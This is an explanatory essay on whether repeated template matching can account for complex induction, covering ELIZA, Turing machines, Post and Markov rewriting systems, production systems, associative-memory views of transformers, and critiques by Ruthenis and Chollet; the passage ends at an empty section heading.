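# Can template matching account for all complex induction?

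## Templates, Turing-completeness and induction explained

In template matching, a person or program produces an answer by finding a stored pattern that fits the case and adapting the response that goes with it, rather than working the answer out from scratch. A clerk who answers complaints from a file of standard letters does this. Some people think that apparent reasoning in today's language models, and perhaps in humans, is template matching on a very large scale.

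An obvious objection is that a set of templates covers only cases like those already in it, whereas people sometimes draw new kinds of conclusions. Defenders commonly reply that a system that applies templates repeatedly and stores the intermediate results can carry out any computation. If that is right, such a system can make any inference that a computer could.

The question comes from old mathematical results on rewriting strings of symbols and a recent dispute over whether language models reason, rather than from a single founding text. One side of that dispute regards the models as ever larger stores of template problems. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) describes a wide gap in the broader dispute between people who infer from a model's conversation that it thinks and people who grant that it converses well but deny that it is intelligent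 at all.

### Look-up tables, templates and rewriting systems

A template is a stored pattern of fixed parts and slots, paired with an output to produce when an input matches the pattern. Any item of a given kind can fill a slot, which programmers call a variable or a wildcard.

Templates without slots form a look-up table, which pairs each complete input with its output, as a printed list of train fares does. The table is reliable for the inputs it lists but useless for any others, however similar they are to listed ones. It also quickly becomes too large to be practical. Covering every twenty-word string from a vocabulary of a thousand words would take 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) rows.

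Slots get around this, because one template works for every filling. A classic example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained it by imagining a foreigner with a good ear but little English who hears someone say "I am very unhappy these days". The foreigner understands only "I am", but wants to seem sympathetic, so he asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. He has applied "a kind of template" that works whatever the remaining words mean.

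ELIZA's templates consist of a decomposition rule, which splits the user's sentence, and a reassembly rule, which builds the reply. In Weizenbaum's example, the decomposition rule is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each zero matches any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserts the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". A slot can also require a set number of words. The rule (0 YOU 1 ME) requires exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it fits the first sentence but not "It seems you love and hate me".

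In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me" and the program prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU". The program copies "takes care of" from the user, changes "me" to "you", and the template supplies the rest. To choose a template, the program scans the sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries its decomposition rules in order. A catch-all rule such as (0 YOU 0) comes last because it always matches.

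When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a contentless remark or, under certain conditions, returns to something from earlier in the conversation. Near the end of the published conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has to do with the boyfriend who made the user come in, a detail from the opening lines. This is memory of a sort, but the program only retrieves an earlier transformation and prints it without processing it further.

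A rewriting system applies a set of templates repeatedly to a string. Each step replaces a matched part with another string, and later steps can match the result. For example, a single template might replace BA with AB wherever it occurs. Starting from BBA, it gives BAB and then ABB, where it stops because nothing matches any more. Repeated in this way, the template will put any string of As and Bs into alphabetical order, however long the string.

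No finite set of templates applied only once can do the same. A slot copies an unbroken run of the input into the output, and in a string such as BABABABA no run longer than two letters is already in order. Each template has a fixed number of slots, so none in the set can sort a long enough string of this kind. The single sorting template succeeds because it is applied repeatedly.

Real programs do not always fall clearly on one side of this line. DOCTOR, ELIZA's most famous script, caricatures a psychotherapist. Its rule for the word "I'm" is printed in *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025), an account of getting Weizenbaum's recovered code to run again. Given "I'm sad", the rule first swaps "I'm" for "you're", then rewrites the result as "you are sad", and then hands this to the templates for the keyword "I". One template thus prepares the input for another, and the user sees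 only the final reply. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)* (Hay, 2024), the surviving code from March 1965 lacks this feature, but Weizenbaum had added it by the time he submitted his paper that September.

### Turing machines and Turing-completeness

The usual standard for judging how much a rewriting system can do is the Turing machine, an abstract device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* gives, the machine has a tape of squares, each with a 0 or a 1 on it, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, it erases the scanned symbol, prints a symbol in its place, moves to a neighbouring square and enters a new state. A fixed table of instructions determines each step from the current state and the scanned symbol.

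A small example uses a variant in which squares may also be blank. To add one to a binary numeral, the machine starts at the right-hand digit and needs three instructions:

- on a 1, print 0, move left and carry on;
- on a 0, print 1 and stop;
- on a blank, print 1 and stop.

A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two digits to 0 and the next digit to the left to 1. Each of its instructions pairs a condition with something to produce, much as a template does. The proofs that rewriting systems are universal computers rely on this similarity.

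Definitions of a Turing machine differ in the literature, but the same tasks are computable under all of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes. A single machine can also perform any of these tasks. Turing described a universal machine that takes a description of any other machine on its tape, as a list of instructions, and then behaves as that machine would.

A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. It needs conditional steps, so that what it does next depends on what it finds. It also needs repetition with no limit set in advance, as in the adding machine above, which has to continue for as long as it keeps meeting 1s. Finally, it needs memory that can grow without bound. The sorting template has conditional steps and repetition, but its string never gets longer, so it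 has no room for the intermediate results that a harder problem would need.

No physical machine has unbounded memory either. Lane and colleagues report that the IBM 7094 on which ELIZA ran gave its users 32,000 words of memory. When people call a real programming language or program Turing-complete, they mean that it would be if someone added more memory whenever it ran short.

ELIZA itself may be Turing-complete. In *Joseph Weizenbaum’s 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, the programmer Anthony Hay (anthay) reports that he helped to show this for the 1966 version, and he has posted ELIZA scripts that act as Turing machines. If his account of his own work is correct, a program built to simulate understanding could, with a suitable script, in principle compute anything that any computer can. The DOCTOR script uses almost none of that capacity.

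"Any computation" is usually defined by the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. The thesis states that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that logicians call an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" of that person.

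The Church-Turing thesis is a thesis rather than a theorem because "effective" is an informal notion, so it cannot be proved directly. The support for it is still strong. Church had offered two definitions that looked nothing like Turing's, one of which builds up a function's values by repeated substitution, yet all three define exactly the same functions. In 1936, Church and Turing both used the thesis to argue that some problems cannot be solved mechanically, including the problem of deciding, for every formula of a central system of logic, whether it is provable.

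Given the fourth condition on effective methods, the thesis implies only that a Turing-complete set of templates can do whatever a person could do by rote. The defence of templates also needs the premise that everything people do when they think could be done by rote, which it assumes implicitly by using the word "computable". Rapaport thinks this premise is a reasonable bet. He argues that researchers have already shown many aspects of cognition to be computable, and that there is no generally accepted argument that any essential aspect is not, with the possible exception of conscious experience. The lack of a disproof gives the premise some support but falls well short of proving it.

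### Induction, simple and complex

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved cases, rules or explanations. Unlike in deduction, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion, an inductive conclusion may be wrong however good the evidence is.

Gregor Mendel's nineteenth-century work on peas illustrates both simple and complex induction. Mendel crossed tall plants with short ones and got only tall offspring. When those offspring fertilised themselves, short plants reappeared, about one for every three tall ones. Expecting the same ratio from next year's plants is a simple induction that extrapolates an observed regularity. Mendel went much further, concluding that each plant holds two hereditary factors for height, that it passes one of them to each offspring, and that the factor for tallness masks the factor for shortness.

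Mendel's inference is an example of complex induction because its conclusion is a structured theory, not just a repetition of an observed regularity. Complex induction can also produce a structured rule or model. Mendel inferred factors that nobody had seen and that were not recorded in his counts. He could then use deduction to derive predictions from the theory. For example, it implies that about half the offspring of a hybrid and a short plant should be short, a ratio that does not appear in the original counts.

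A machine that follows fixed rules can make inferences whose conclusions are not guaranteed to be true. For example, a program can generate a hypothesis from a table of counts. Each step is completely determined by the one before, so the rules determine which hypothesis the program reaches, but that hypothesis can still be false.

The sufficiency claim is that template application can account for all complex induction. Finding many theories that templates could have produced would not establish this claim, because a single theory that they could not have produced would refute it.

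Systematic generalisation, a related ability, comes up constantly in arguments over the sufficiency claim. It means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly because one has grasped the rule for combining them. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" and knows what a fox is will understand "the fox chased the dog" on first hearing it. Memorising both sentences would not count as generalising.

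### How a language model produces text

A language model, as Rapaport uses the term, is a transformer, a type of neural network, trained only to predict strings. To continue a text, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the network scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, using a measure learned in training, and draws information from the earlier positions in proportion to their scores. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

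The scoring partly resembles template matching, but a transformer's matches come in degrees, while an ELIZA rule either fits or fails. Weizenbaum could also read his rules off a printout, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a trained network. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network contains anything that should be called a "template".

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. To multiply 47 × 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then answer 1,692. The model makes another pass through its layers for each token it writes, and the text stores the partial results. Without this text, it would have to produce the first token of the answer in one pass, and the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. Similarly, a rewriting system can apply its rules repeatedly to its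 own output, while one-pass templates are applied only once.

### Computing, learning and explaining

People who ask whether template matching is enough for complex induction often conflate three questions. The first is whether a template system can compute the inference, meaning that some set of templates would take Mendel's counts and return his factors. The second is whether the system can learn to make the inference from a feasible amount of data and computation. The third is whether calling the inference template matching explains it.

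If Hay is right that ELIZA is Turing-complete, then for any computable inference there is a script that would make ELIZA perform it, but ELIZA has no means of finding that script. Weizenbaum named the program after the heroine of *Pygmalion* because users could improve it bit by bit, but they had to make all the improvements themselves. Hay compared two early DOCTOR scripts. The rule for the word "what" has three possible replies in one and nine in the other, and someone had to type in the additional six.

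Weizenbaum began his paper on ELIZA with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. He wrote that once an observer has seen how a clever program works, it looks like "a mere collection of procedures", and the observer moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. This is reasonable for ELIZA, because anyone who has the script can identify the rule behind each reply and predict how the program will respond to a new sentence. Someone who is told only that a process consists of templates, and not which ones, can do neither.

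Weizenbaum's maxim can also mislead in the other direction. The machine that adds one to a binary numeral has three instructions. All are trivial and none is about addition, yet the machine does add. So the fact that a process breaks down into simple steps is not by itself evidence that it isn't reasoning.

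## The view that repeated template application is enough

Defenders of the sufficiency claim rely on the fact that very simple steps can add up to something that no single step does. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every induction that people make is computable.
2. Repeated template application, with somewhere to keep the intermediate results, can compute anything computable.
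3. So, for every induction that people make, there is a template system that makes it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about what templates can compute is a theorem if "computable" means computable by a Turing machine. The dispute is over the premise that human induction is computable. Rapaport regards this as a reasonable bet, but the physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer could do. Few logicians accept Penrose's argument. The premise requires only that some program would draw the same conclusions as people from the same evidence, not that the brain runs such a program.

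The conclusion is also limited to the existence of a suitable template system. One can know that some sequence of turns solves a scrambled Rubik's cube without knowing the sequence. Likewise, the argument does not identify the templates that would produce Mendel's theory or show that he used any. Concluding that people or language models actually reason by template would require further evidence about them.

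### Post's productions and Markov's algorithms

In 1943, the logician Emil Post described a very general kind of template system. It consists of one or more starting strings and a finite list of templates, which he called productions. Suppose that the only symbols are [ and ], that the starting string is [], and that X and Y are slots that any string can fill. Three productions then generate every string of correctly paired brackets:

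- X → [X] puts a pair of brackets around a string;
- X → XX repeats a string;
- XY → X[]Y inserts a new pair anywhere.

Repeating [] gives [][], and putting brackets around that gives [[][]]. No sequence of these productions gives an unpaired string such as ][.

Post's productions can have many slots, but he proved that one slot is enough. For any such system, one can construct another whose templates all have the form gX → Xh. Each template takes a string that begins with g, deletes g from the front, and adds h at the end. The new system may need extra symbols, but it generates the same strings of original symbols. Elaborate templates are convenient but add no computing power.

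Several of Post's productions may apply to a string at once, and nothing determines which to use. In the early 1950s, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. removed this choice. A Markov algorithm is an ordered list of templates. At each step, the algorithm finds the first template in the list that matches any part of the string, replaces the leftmost match, and returns to the top of the list. It stops when no template matches, or just after it uses a template marked as final. Markov's templates have no visible slots, but they work as though they had one on either side, since the text before and after the match stays unchanged.

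A list of three templates converts binary numerals into strokes, so that the number five, for example, becomes five strokes. In order, the templates are:

- `|0` → `0||`
- `1` → `0|`
- `0` → nothing

Binary 101 is five. Given `101`, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. `1` → `0|` gives `0|01`
2. `|0` → `0||` gives `00||1`
3. `1` → `0|` gives `00||0|`
4. `|0` → `0||` gives `00|0|||`
5. `|0` → `0||` gives `000|||||`
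6. deleting a `0` gives `00|||||`
7. deleting a `0` gives `0|||||`
8. deleting a `0` gives `|||||`

The method works because a stroke doubles whenever it passes a 0 on its right. Each 1 becomes a 0 and a stroke, which then doubles once for every digit to the right of the original 1. In 101, the left-hand 1 has two digits to its right, so its stroke becomes two and then four. The right-hand 1 adds one more, making five. The value of a binary digit also doubles with each place to the left, so the same three templates convert binary numerals of any length.

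The order of the templates matters. If the deleting template came first, 101 would lose its 0 immediately and end up as two strokes. The list would then count the 1s in a numeral instead of converting it.

The templates also need room to work: a string of twenty 1s turns into more than a million strokes.

### Encoding a Turing machine in templates

Converting numerals is only one computation. To prove the premise in general, one has to show that templates can imitate any Turing machine, and the machine that adds one to a binary numeral shows how. Write its tape as a string, with # marking the left end of the written part, and put a letter for the machine's current state immediately to the right of the scanned digit. If q is the state in which the machine is adding, its three instructions become three templates:

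- `1q` → `q0` (on a 1, print 0 and move left);
- `0q` → `1` (on a 0, print 1 and stop);
- `#q` → `#1` (on a blank, print 1 and stop).

To add one to eleven, the system starts with `#1011q` and produces `#101q0`, `#10q00` and finally `#1100`, which is twelve. Moving the head left just means swapping q with the digit beside it.

A template for an instruction that moves right must also include the next symbol. Suppose a machine in state q should replace a with c, move right and enter state p. For each symbol b that might come next, there is a template `aqb` → `cbp`. A few more templates add a blank square when the head passes the end of the written part. A Turing machine has finitely many states and symbols, so the set of templates is always finite. The string contains only one state letter, so at each step there is only one place where a template can match.

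The encoding relies on the fact that each step of a Turing machine depends on the state and the scanned symbol, never on the head's position, so one finite table works for tapes of every length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) emphasises this feature. The researchers built a memory on this principle and trained only the controller that operates it. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger memory, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A small set of local rules thus extended far beyond the examples, although the researchers supplied the structure of the memory themselves.

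Templates can also encode Turing's universal machine, which behaves like any other machine whose description is on its tape. The sufficiency argument then requires only one fixed set of templates for all inductions, provided that the starting string contains the right description for each. But whatever is distinctive about Mendel's inference would then be in the starting string, and somebody would have to write it.

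### Production systems in psychology

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought productions into psychology. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they studied people who talked aloud while solving puzzles, and wrote productions to reproduce the steps those people reported. In one puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and the solver knows at the start that D is 5.

A psychological production has a condition and an action, and works on a small set of facts in working memory rather than on a string. In each cycle, the system finds the productions whose conditions match those facts, chooses one and carries out its action, which usually changes the facts and so allows other productions to match. For the puzzle, one production might apply when both digits in a column are known, and its action would be to add them, record the last digit of the sum and carry the rest.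 The right-hand column is D + D = T, so this production records that T is 0 and carries 1. The next column is L + L = R. Another production, for columns that add a digit to itself and a carried 1, can now record that R is odd, although L is still unknown.

The conclusion that R is odd is deduced, but the example shows how a chain of templates can reach a conclusion that none of them contains. By 1976, Newell and Simon were proposing that symbol-manipulating systems have everything general intelligence requires. They also hypothesized that such systems solve problems by heuristic search.

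Two later systems developed the approach. Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building in the early 1980s, uses productions in a single architecture meant to cover all of cognition. ACT-R, from the psychologist John Anderson, combines productions with a separate store of facts. It predicts people's response times and errors from how readily each fact comes to mind.

Soar can also form new productions through a process called chunking. When its existing productions do not settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Suppose it has to get block A onto block B, and no production favours moving A onto B over moving A onto the table. Soar simulates both moves, finds that one achieves the goal, and selects it. It then traces which facts the result depended on, replaces the particular blocks with slots, and stores a new production: if the goal is to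 have x on y, and x can move onto y, prefer that move. If Soar later has to get block C onto block D, the new production applies at once and there is no impasse.

Chunking partly answers the complaint that a template system can never go beyond the templates someone gave it. However, a chunk records a result that existing productions had already reached in more steps. Chunking alone makes Soar faster, but it would produce a concept such as Mendel's hereditary factor only if Soar's productions could already construct one.

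Unlike the argument from computability, production systems supply particular templates that researchers can compare with what people say and how long they take when solving a puzzle. A good fit is evidence that people solve that puzzle in roughly the way the system does. It is weaker evidence about induction in general, because researchers have usually written the starting productions themselves, for one task at a time.

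### The Associative Turing Machine

Neural networks match by degree. An associative memory, for example, stores pairs of patterns and, given something similar to one member of a pair, returns the other. *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* describes such a network with three layers. One layer measures how similar the input is to each stored pattern, another selects a winning pattern, and the last produces the output paired with that pattern. The network can represent any fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, but by itself it amounts to a look-up table that tolerates inexact matches.

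Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, once had a fairly low opinion of such memories. In *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, he described deep networks as approximate look-up tables, which are too weak on their own for language or logic. He suggested that hidden states and recurrence, in which a network's results feed back into it, could turn such tables into powerful computers. Siegelmann (1992) had already proved that a recurrent network of about 1,000 simple units can be a universal computer, provided that the units can store fractions of unlimited length. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, similarly attributes recent progress in AI to memory, while others attribute it to increasingly sophisticated architectures. On this view, a system needs little more than a state that it repeatedly updates and a reliable way to look up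 its own history.

Poggio now argues, much more boldly, that intelligence emerges from associative memory, beginning with the reflexes of early animals (*Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, 2026). His main example from AI is attention, the scoring mechanism in a transformer. The network compares a list of numbers for each position in the text, called a query, with other lists called keys, each paired with a value. If the comparison gives the pairs scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight on value i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all pairs j. The output is the weighted average of the values.

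Suppose three pairs score 4, 1 and 0. The best match gets about 94% of the weight. Tripling all three scores raises its share to more than 99.9%. Attention can thus blend many stored items or act almost like a template that selects one. Poggio also shows that when all query and key vectors have the same norm, these weights equal those in an older type of associative memory, which weights each stored item by its distance from the input.

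He cites an experiment on a small image-recognition transformer. The experiment replaced both of the transformer's main parts, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers that process their output, with memories of this older type. Accuracy on three standard image sets fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points, for example from 75.6% to 75.1% on the easiest set. This supports the claim that a transformer is built from similarity matchers, but it isn't evidence that similarity matchers can reason, because the task was to classify pictures in a single pass.

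The link to reasoning comes from the Associative Turing Machine, which Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, present as a reply to critics who regard language models as statistical mimics. The machine repeats two steps:

- **Read:** it forms a query from its current state, and the memory returns a mix of the items that match best.
- **Update:** a function combines what came back with the old state to produce a new state.

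For the machine that adds one to a binary numeral, the memory would store three key-value pairs, one for each instruction. One pair would have the key "adding, and the digit is 1" and the value "print 0, move left and keep adding". At each step, the machine would query the memory with its state and the current digit, retrieve an instruction and carry it out. If the matching is sharp enough and the update removes any small error left by the blending, the machine behaves exactly like the rewriting system above.

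Poggio and Buchet argue that a transformer has the same structure. Attention does the reading, the feed-forward layers do the updating, and the keys and values serve as the stored program. The program comes from training, which gradually adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. They describe this process, gradient descent, as the programmer, and conclude that language models are "silicon computers that have learned their own operating system".

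Poggio (2026) gives the formal version of this view in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, a draft book. Its third chapter encodes a Turing machine's tape and instruction table in associative memory and sketches a proof that the result is Turing-complete. Poggio warns that the draft, which he wrote with the language models Gemini and GPT, contains errors. The theorem is still plausible, because a memory that returns the right instruction for every combination of state and symbol can serve as the instruction table.

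It is less clear that this theorem applies to actual transformers. Another chapter of the draft calls the transformer a "read-only" Associative Turing Machine and discusses lasting state and learning during use as ways to improve on it. This fits poorly with the blog post's claim that a transformer simply is such a machine, since a Turing machine has to write as well as read. A language model does write when it adds tokens to a text and reads them back, and other researchers have proved that transformers are universal under various assumptions about this process.

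Memory is another difficulty. *Neural Computers* (2026) points out that a particular network with finite precision and fixed memory cannot be Turing-complete, even if its general design is. A longer text gives a transformer more to read but may make its reading less reliable. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) reports a theoretical result that a transformer's associative memory may gradually converge as the text grows, so that the model learns less from what it reads.

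Describing gradient descent as a programmer also assumes that training can find the right keys and values, which the theorem does not prove.

### Translating nonsense words

Universality proofs show what a system could do with the right contents. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), psychologist Gary Lupyan and Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas tested how far matching goes in existing models. They took ordinary English passages and replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with random but pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ed". They then asked language models to translate the results into normal English.

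In one passage from an unpublished text, "He dragged a second chair" was changed to "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the whole passage, altered in the same way, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The replacement words were random, so the model could not have looked them up in a dictionary.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain results like this with construction grammar, the theory that knowing a language means knowing a large stock of patterns. Some patterns are fixed, such as "kick the bucket". Others have a slot, such as "jog ___ memory", which accepts "her" but not "envelope's". The most abstract are nearly all slots, like the pattern behind both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". These patterns are templates in the sense used here. Each one alone allows many meanings for "dwushed", but many overlapping ones can together narrow them to a few.

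To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts too new for the models to have seen in training, including a sports report that ESPN had posted the same day. From "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", and it correctly identified a one-year deal worth 12 million dollars. The garbled text kept the original numbers, which are typical of American football. But the model named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth", which nearly reverses the writer's point. It had found the right kind of story and filled some of the slots with typical details.

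A Reddit post shows how much one clue can help. The writer asked whether the ontbijtspek (Dutch breakfast bacon) they had bought was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version of the post as a question about the safety of the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef on sandwiches, very close to the original. To do this, it had to combine the post's structure with knowledge of Dutch food.

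The most extreme test used a paragraph about American law in which the word BLANK replaced every content word. Gemini 3 Pro still worked out that the paragraph was about federal law overriding state law. It also named Massachusetts, as the original had, but wrote about cigarette packets instead of hearing aids. This result is harder to interpret because the original came from a published paper that may have been in the training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas acknowledge this, but note that no model recovered the reference to hearing aids, which suggests reconstruction rather than recall. However, the blanked text contained no clue to Massachusetts, so the model may have drawn on a trace of the paragraph from training, or on a 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode some of the state's limits on cigarette advertising.

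The broader evidence is still preliminary. The researchers also ran the procedure on 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcasts and scripts, and used another model to score how similar each translation was in meaning to the original. They call this a rough measure and say a full account of the results is forthcoming. They give no comparison score for two unrelated passages of the same type, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from matching the genre alone.

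Translation mostly involves recovering a familiar kind of text, which is quite different from inferring a new theory. The study's test with *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure game that combines English grammar with an invented vocabulary, is closer to complex induction. A model playing it tried the commands "inspect" and "look", and each time the game replied "That's not a dape I recognise." After ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a recognised or valid command and gave definitions, some of them tentative, for thirteen other words. It had inferred meanings from the results of its own actions. Players' dictionaries of the language may have been in its training data, but models without web access could not translate the words until they had played the game.

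Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people work in much the same way, although people seem to be worse than the models at reading these texts. They cite everyday failures of logic as evidence. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet many mistook numbers such as 798 for odd ones. People who simply applied the definition would not make this mistake. It could happen if they judged by resemblance to typical even numbers, because 798 contains two odd digits.

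Poggio and Buchet defend transformers by arguing that they are programmable computers underneath. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas instead deny that ordinary thinking is like running a program at all. They hold that messy matching, in which the content of a problem affects how one handles it, is what makes both people and models capable. A Markov algorithm's templates, by contrast, apply to any string that fits, whatever the string is about. The nonsense-word results therefore support the power of pattern matching in a broad sense more strongly than they support the claim that exact templates are enough.

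Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call matching "a key ingredient" of intelligence, but they don't claim that it is enough by itself either. They suggest that people manage mathematics and science by extending it with numerals, diagrams, maps and language. Written notation gives matching a record of intermediate results, which the argument that repeated matching is enough also requires.

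## The view that stored templates only approximate reasoning

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, agrees that language models work by template and considers this their main weakness. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he describes a model's abilities as scattered points in the space of possible problems. Each point is a problem whose solution was in the training data, and the model can also solve problems very close to it. A model may therefore do one task very well and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could also do the second.

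Ruthenis uses "template" loosely, for any stored problem and solution that a model can adapt. In the discussion of his post, he says that a model takes the template closest to the problem and fills in the details. More training gives it a larger store, so the closest template is a better match, and a longer chain of thought lets it search for a more detailed fit. People may start from a stored template too, but Ruthenis thinks they can then build a new model of the problem and correct it until it fits.

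For example, someone explaining Mendel's pea results might start by supposing that heredity works like mixing paint, so that tall and short parents have medium offspring. They would have to correct this model once because the offspring are all tall, again because short plants return in the next generation, and a third time because tall plants outnumber short ones three to one in that generation. By the time the model matched Mendel's, it would retain almost nothing of the paint template.

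### Filling a shape with cut-outs

Ruthenis compares the two methods to colouring in an outline with a pencil and covering it with cut-outs of geometric figures. A rich enough collection of cut-outs can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, but complicated outlines require far bigger collections.

He concedes that a language model with a rich enough store of templates would likewise represent problems as accurately and reliably as a person does. He therefore accepts that some template system could make any inference that people make. But he objects that such a system would require prohibitive resources, perhaps so many that progress would stall at around the level of GPT-4.

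How fast the number of cut-outs rises depends on the shape. If the cut-outs are equal squares, the gap along the edge is roughly as wide as one square. Squares a tenth as wide leave about a tenth of the gap, but covering the shape takes a hundred times as many of them, which may still be manageable. But if a problem has many features that vary independently, each acts like an extra dimension. In ten dimensions, covering the shape with pieces a tenth as wide takes ten billion times as many.

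Ruthenis returned to the question of computing time in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, after OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes prize problem. He notes that a program generating random proofs could in theory prove anything, given enough attempts. But with fifty symbols to choose from, each extra symbol in a proof multiplies the number of candidates by fifty. Ruthenis cares whether a method can reach its target in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. He has no measurements of how computing time grows for language models, so his objection remains a conjecture about them.

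One reader of the 2025 discussion replied that models probably learn more general templates as well. The reader offered this only as an intuition, but it points to a weakness in the comparison with paper cut-outs. Cut-outs are rigid, whereas a template with slots can adapt to its input. A single template can also do more when it is applied repeatedly. For example, replacing BA with AB until no BA remains sorts a string of As and Bs of any length. A pencil similarly fills a shape by repeating one tiny mark, because the person holding it watches the outline and guides it.

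Ruthenis also thought that models failed at steering. He argued in 2025 that as a long task goes on, it becomes very complex to describe with the templates the model started with, and the model loses track of what it is doing. Software agents, for example, broke down once a program's code became complicated enough. A reply to his later post points out that the Navier–Stokes result required keeping thousands of agents on track in parallel.

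Ruthenis calls that result "conceptually stale" because it was laboriously constructed from known pieces using known approaches. He would take even a small new concept from a model more seriously, although he doubts that the distinction between stale and novel results is quite right. His view is also hard to test on mathematical results alone, because somebody has to judge which concepts are new.

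### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, had already made a concession like Ruthenis's in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He imagines a table that pairs situations with actions and responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, this table could master any video game, but it would not become better at generalising, because its measure of similarity never changes.

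Chollet thought the neural networks of the time were much like this table. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

A system's makers can thus buy skill with data or with built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

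skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. To measure the last three quantities, Chollet considers the shortest program that would do the task well enough in a test:

- **Priors** are the fraction of that program's information that the system has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the information in the program. If a slow learner has to meet the same information again, it counts again.
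- **Generalisation difficulty** is the fraction still missing from the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together.

Suppose the program contains 1,000 bits of information, two learners each start with 400 of them, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. A fast learner takes in the other 600 bits once, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.5, for each unit of skill. A slow learner that needs 1,600 bits of experience scores 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 1.6), or 0.25. In practice, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every task.

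The definition allows for cases where stored examples work better than compact rules. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees −0.75 labeled False and 0.15 labeled True. The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are True. The next number, −0.1, is also labeled True. The rule gets this wrong, but a program that stored both earlier cases and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

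Chollet and Ruthenis are also concerned with different resources. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computation, although he says that one could add it. Ruthenis is worried about computation. A program that saw three examples and then tried a billion candidate rules might do well by Chollet's standard and badly by Ruthenis's. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, conflates the two. It finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency and takes this as support for Chollet, but the finding comes from an analysis of what the systems cost to run.

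*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet himself claims only that his definition is useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that his benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. If so, a system that fails the puzzles could still be more than a store of templates, and passing them would not show that a system can reason about much else.

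### Retrieving a program and writing a new one

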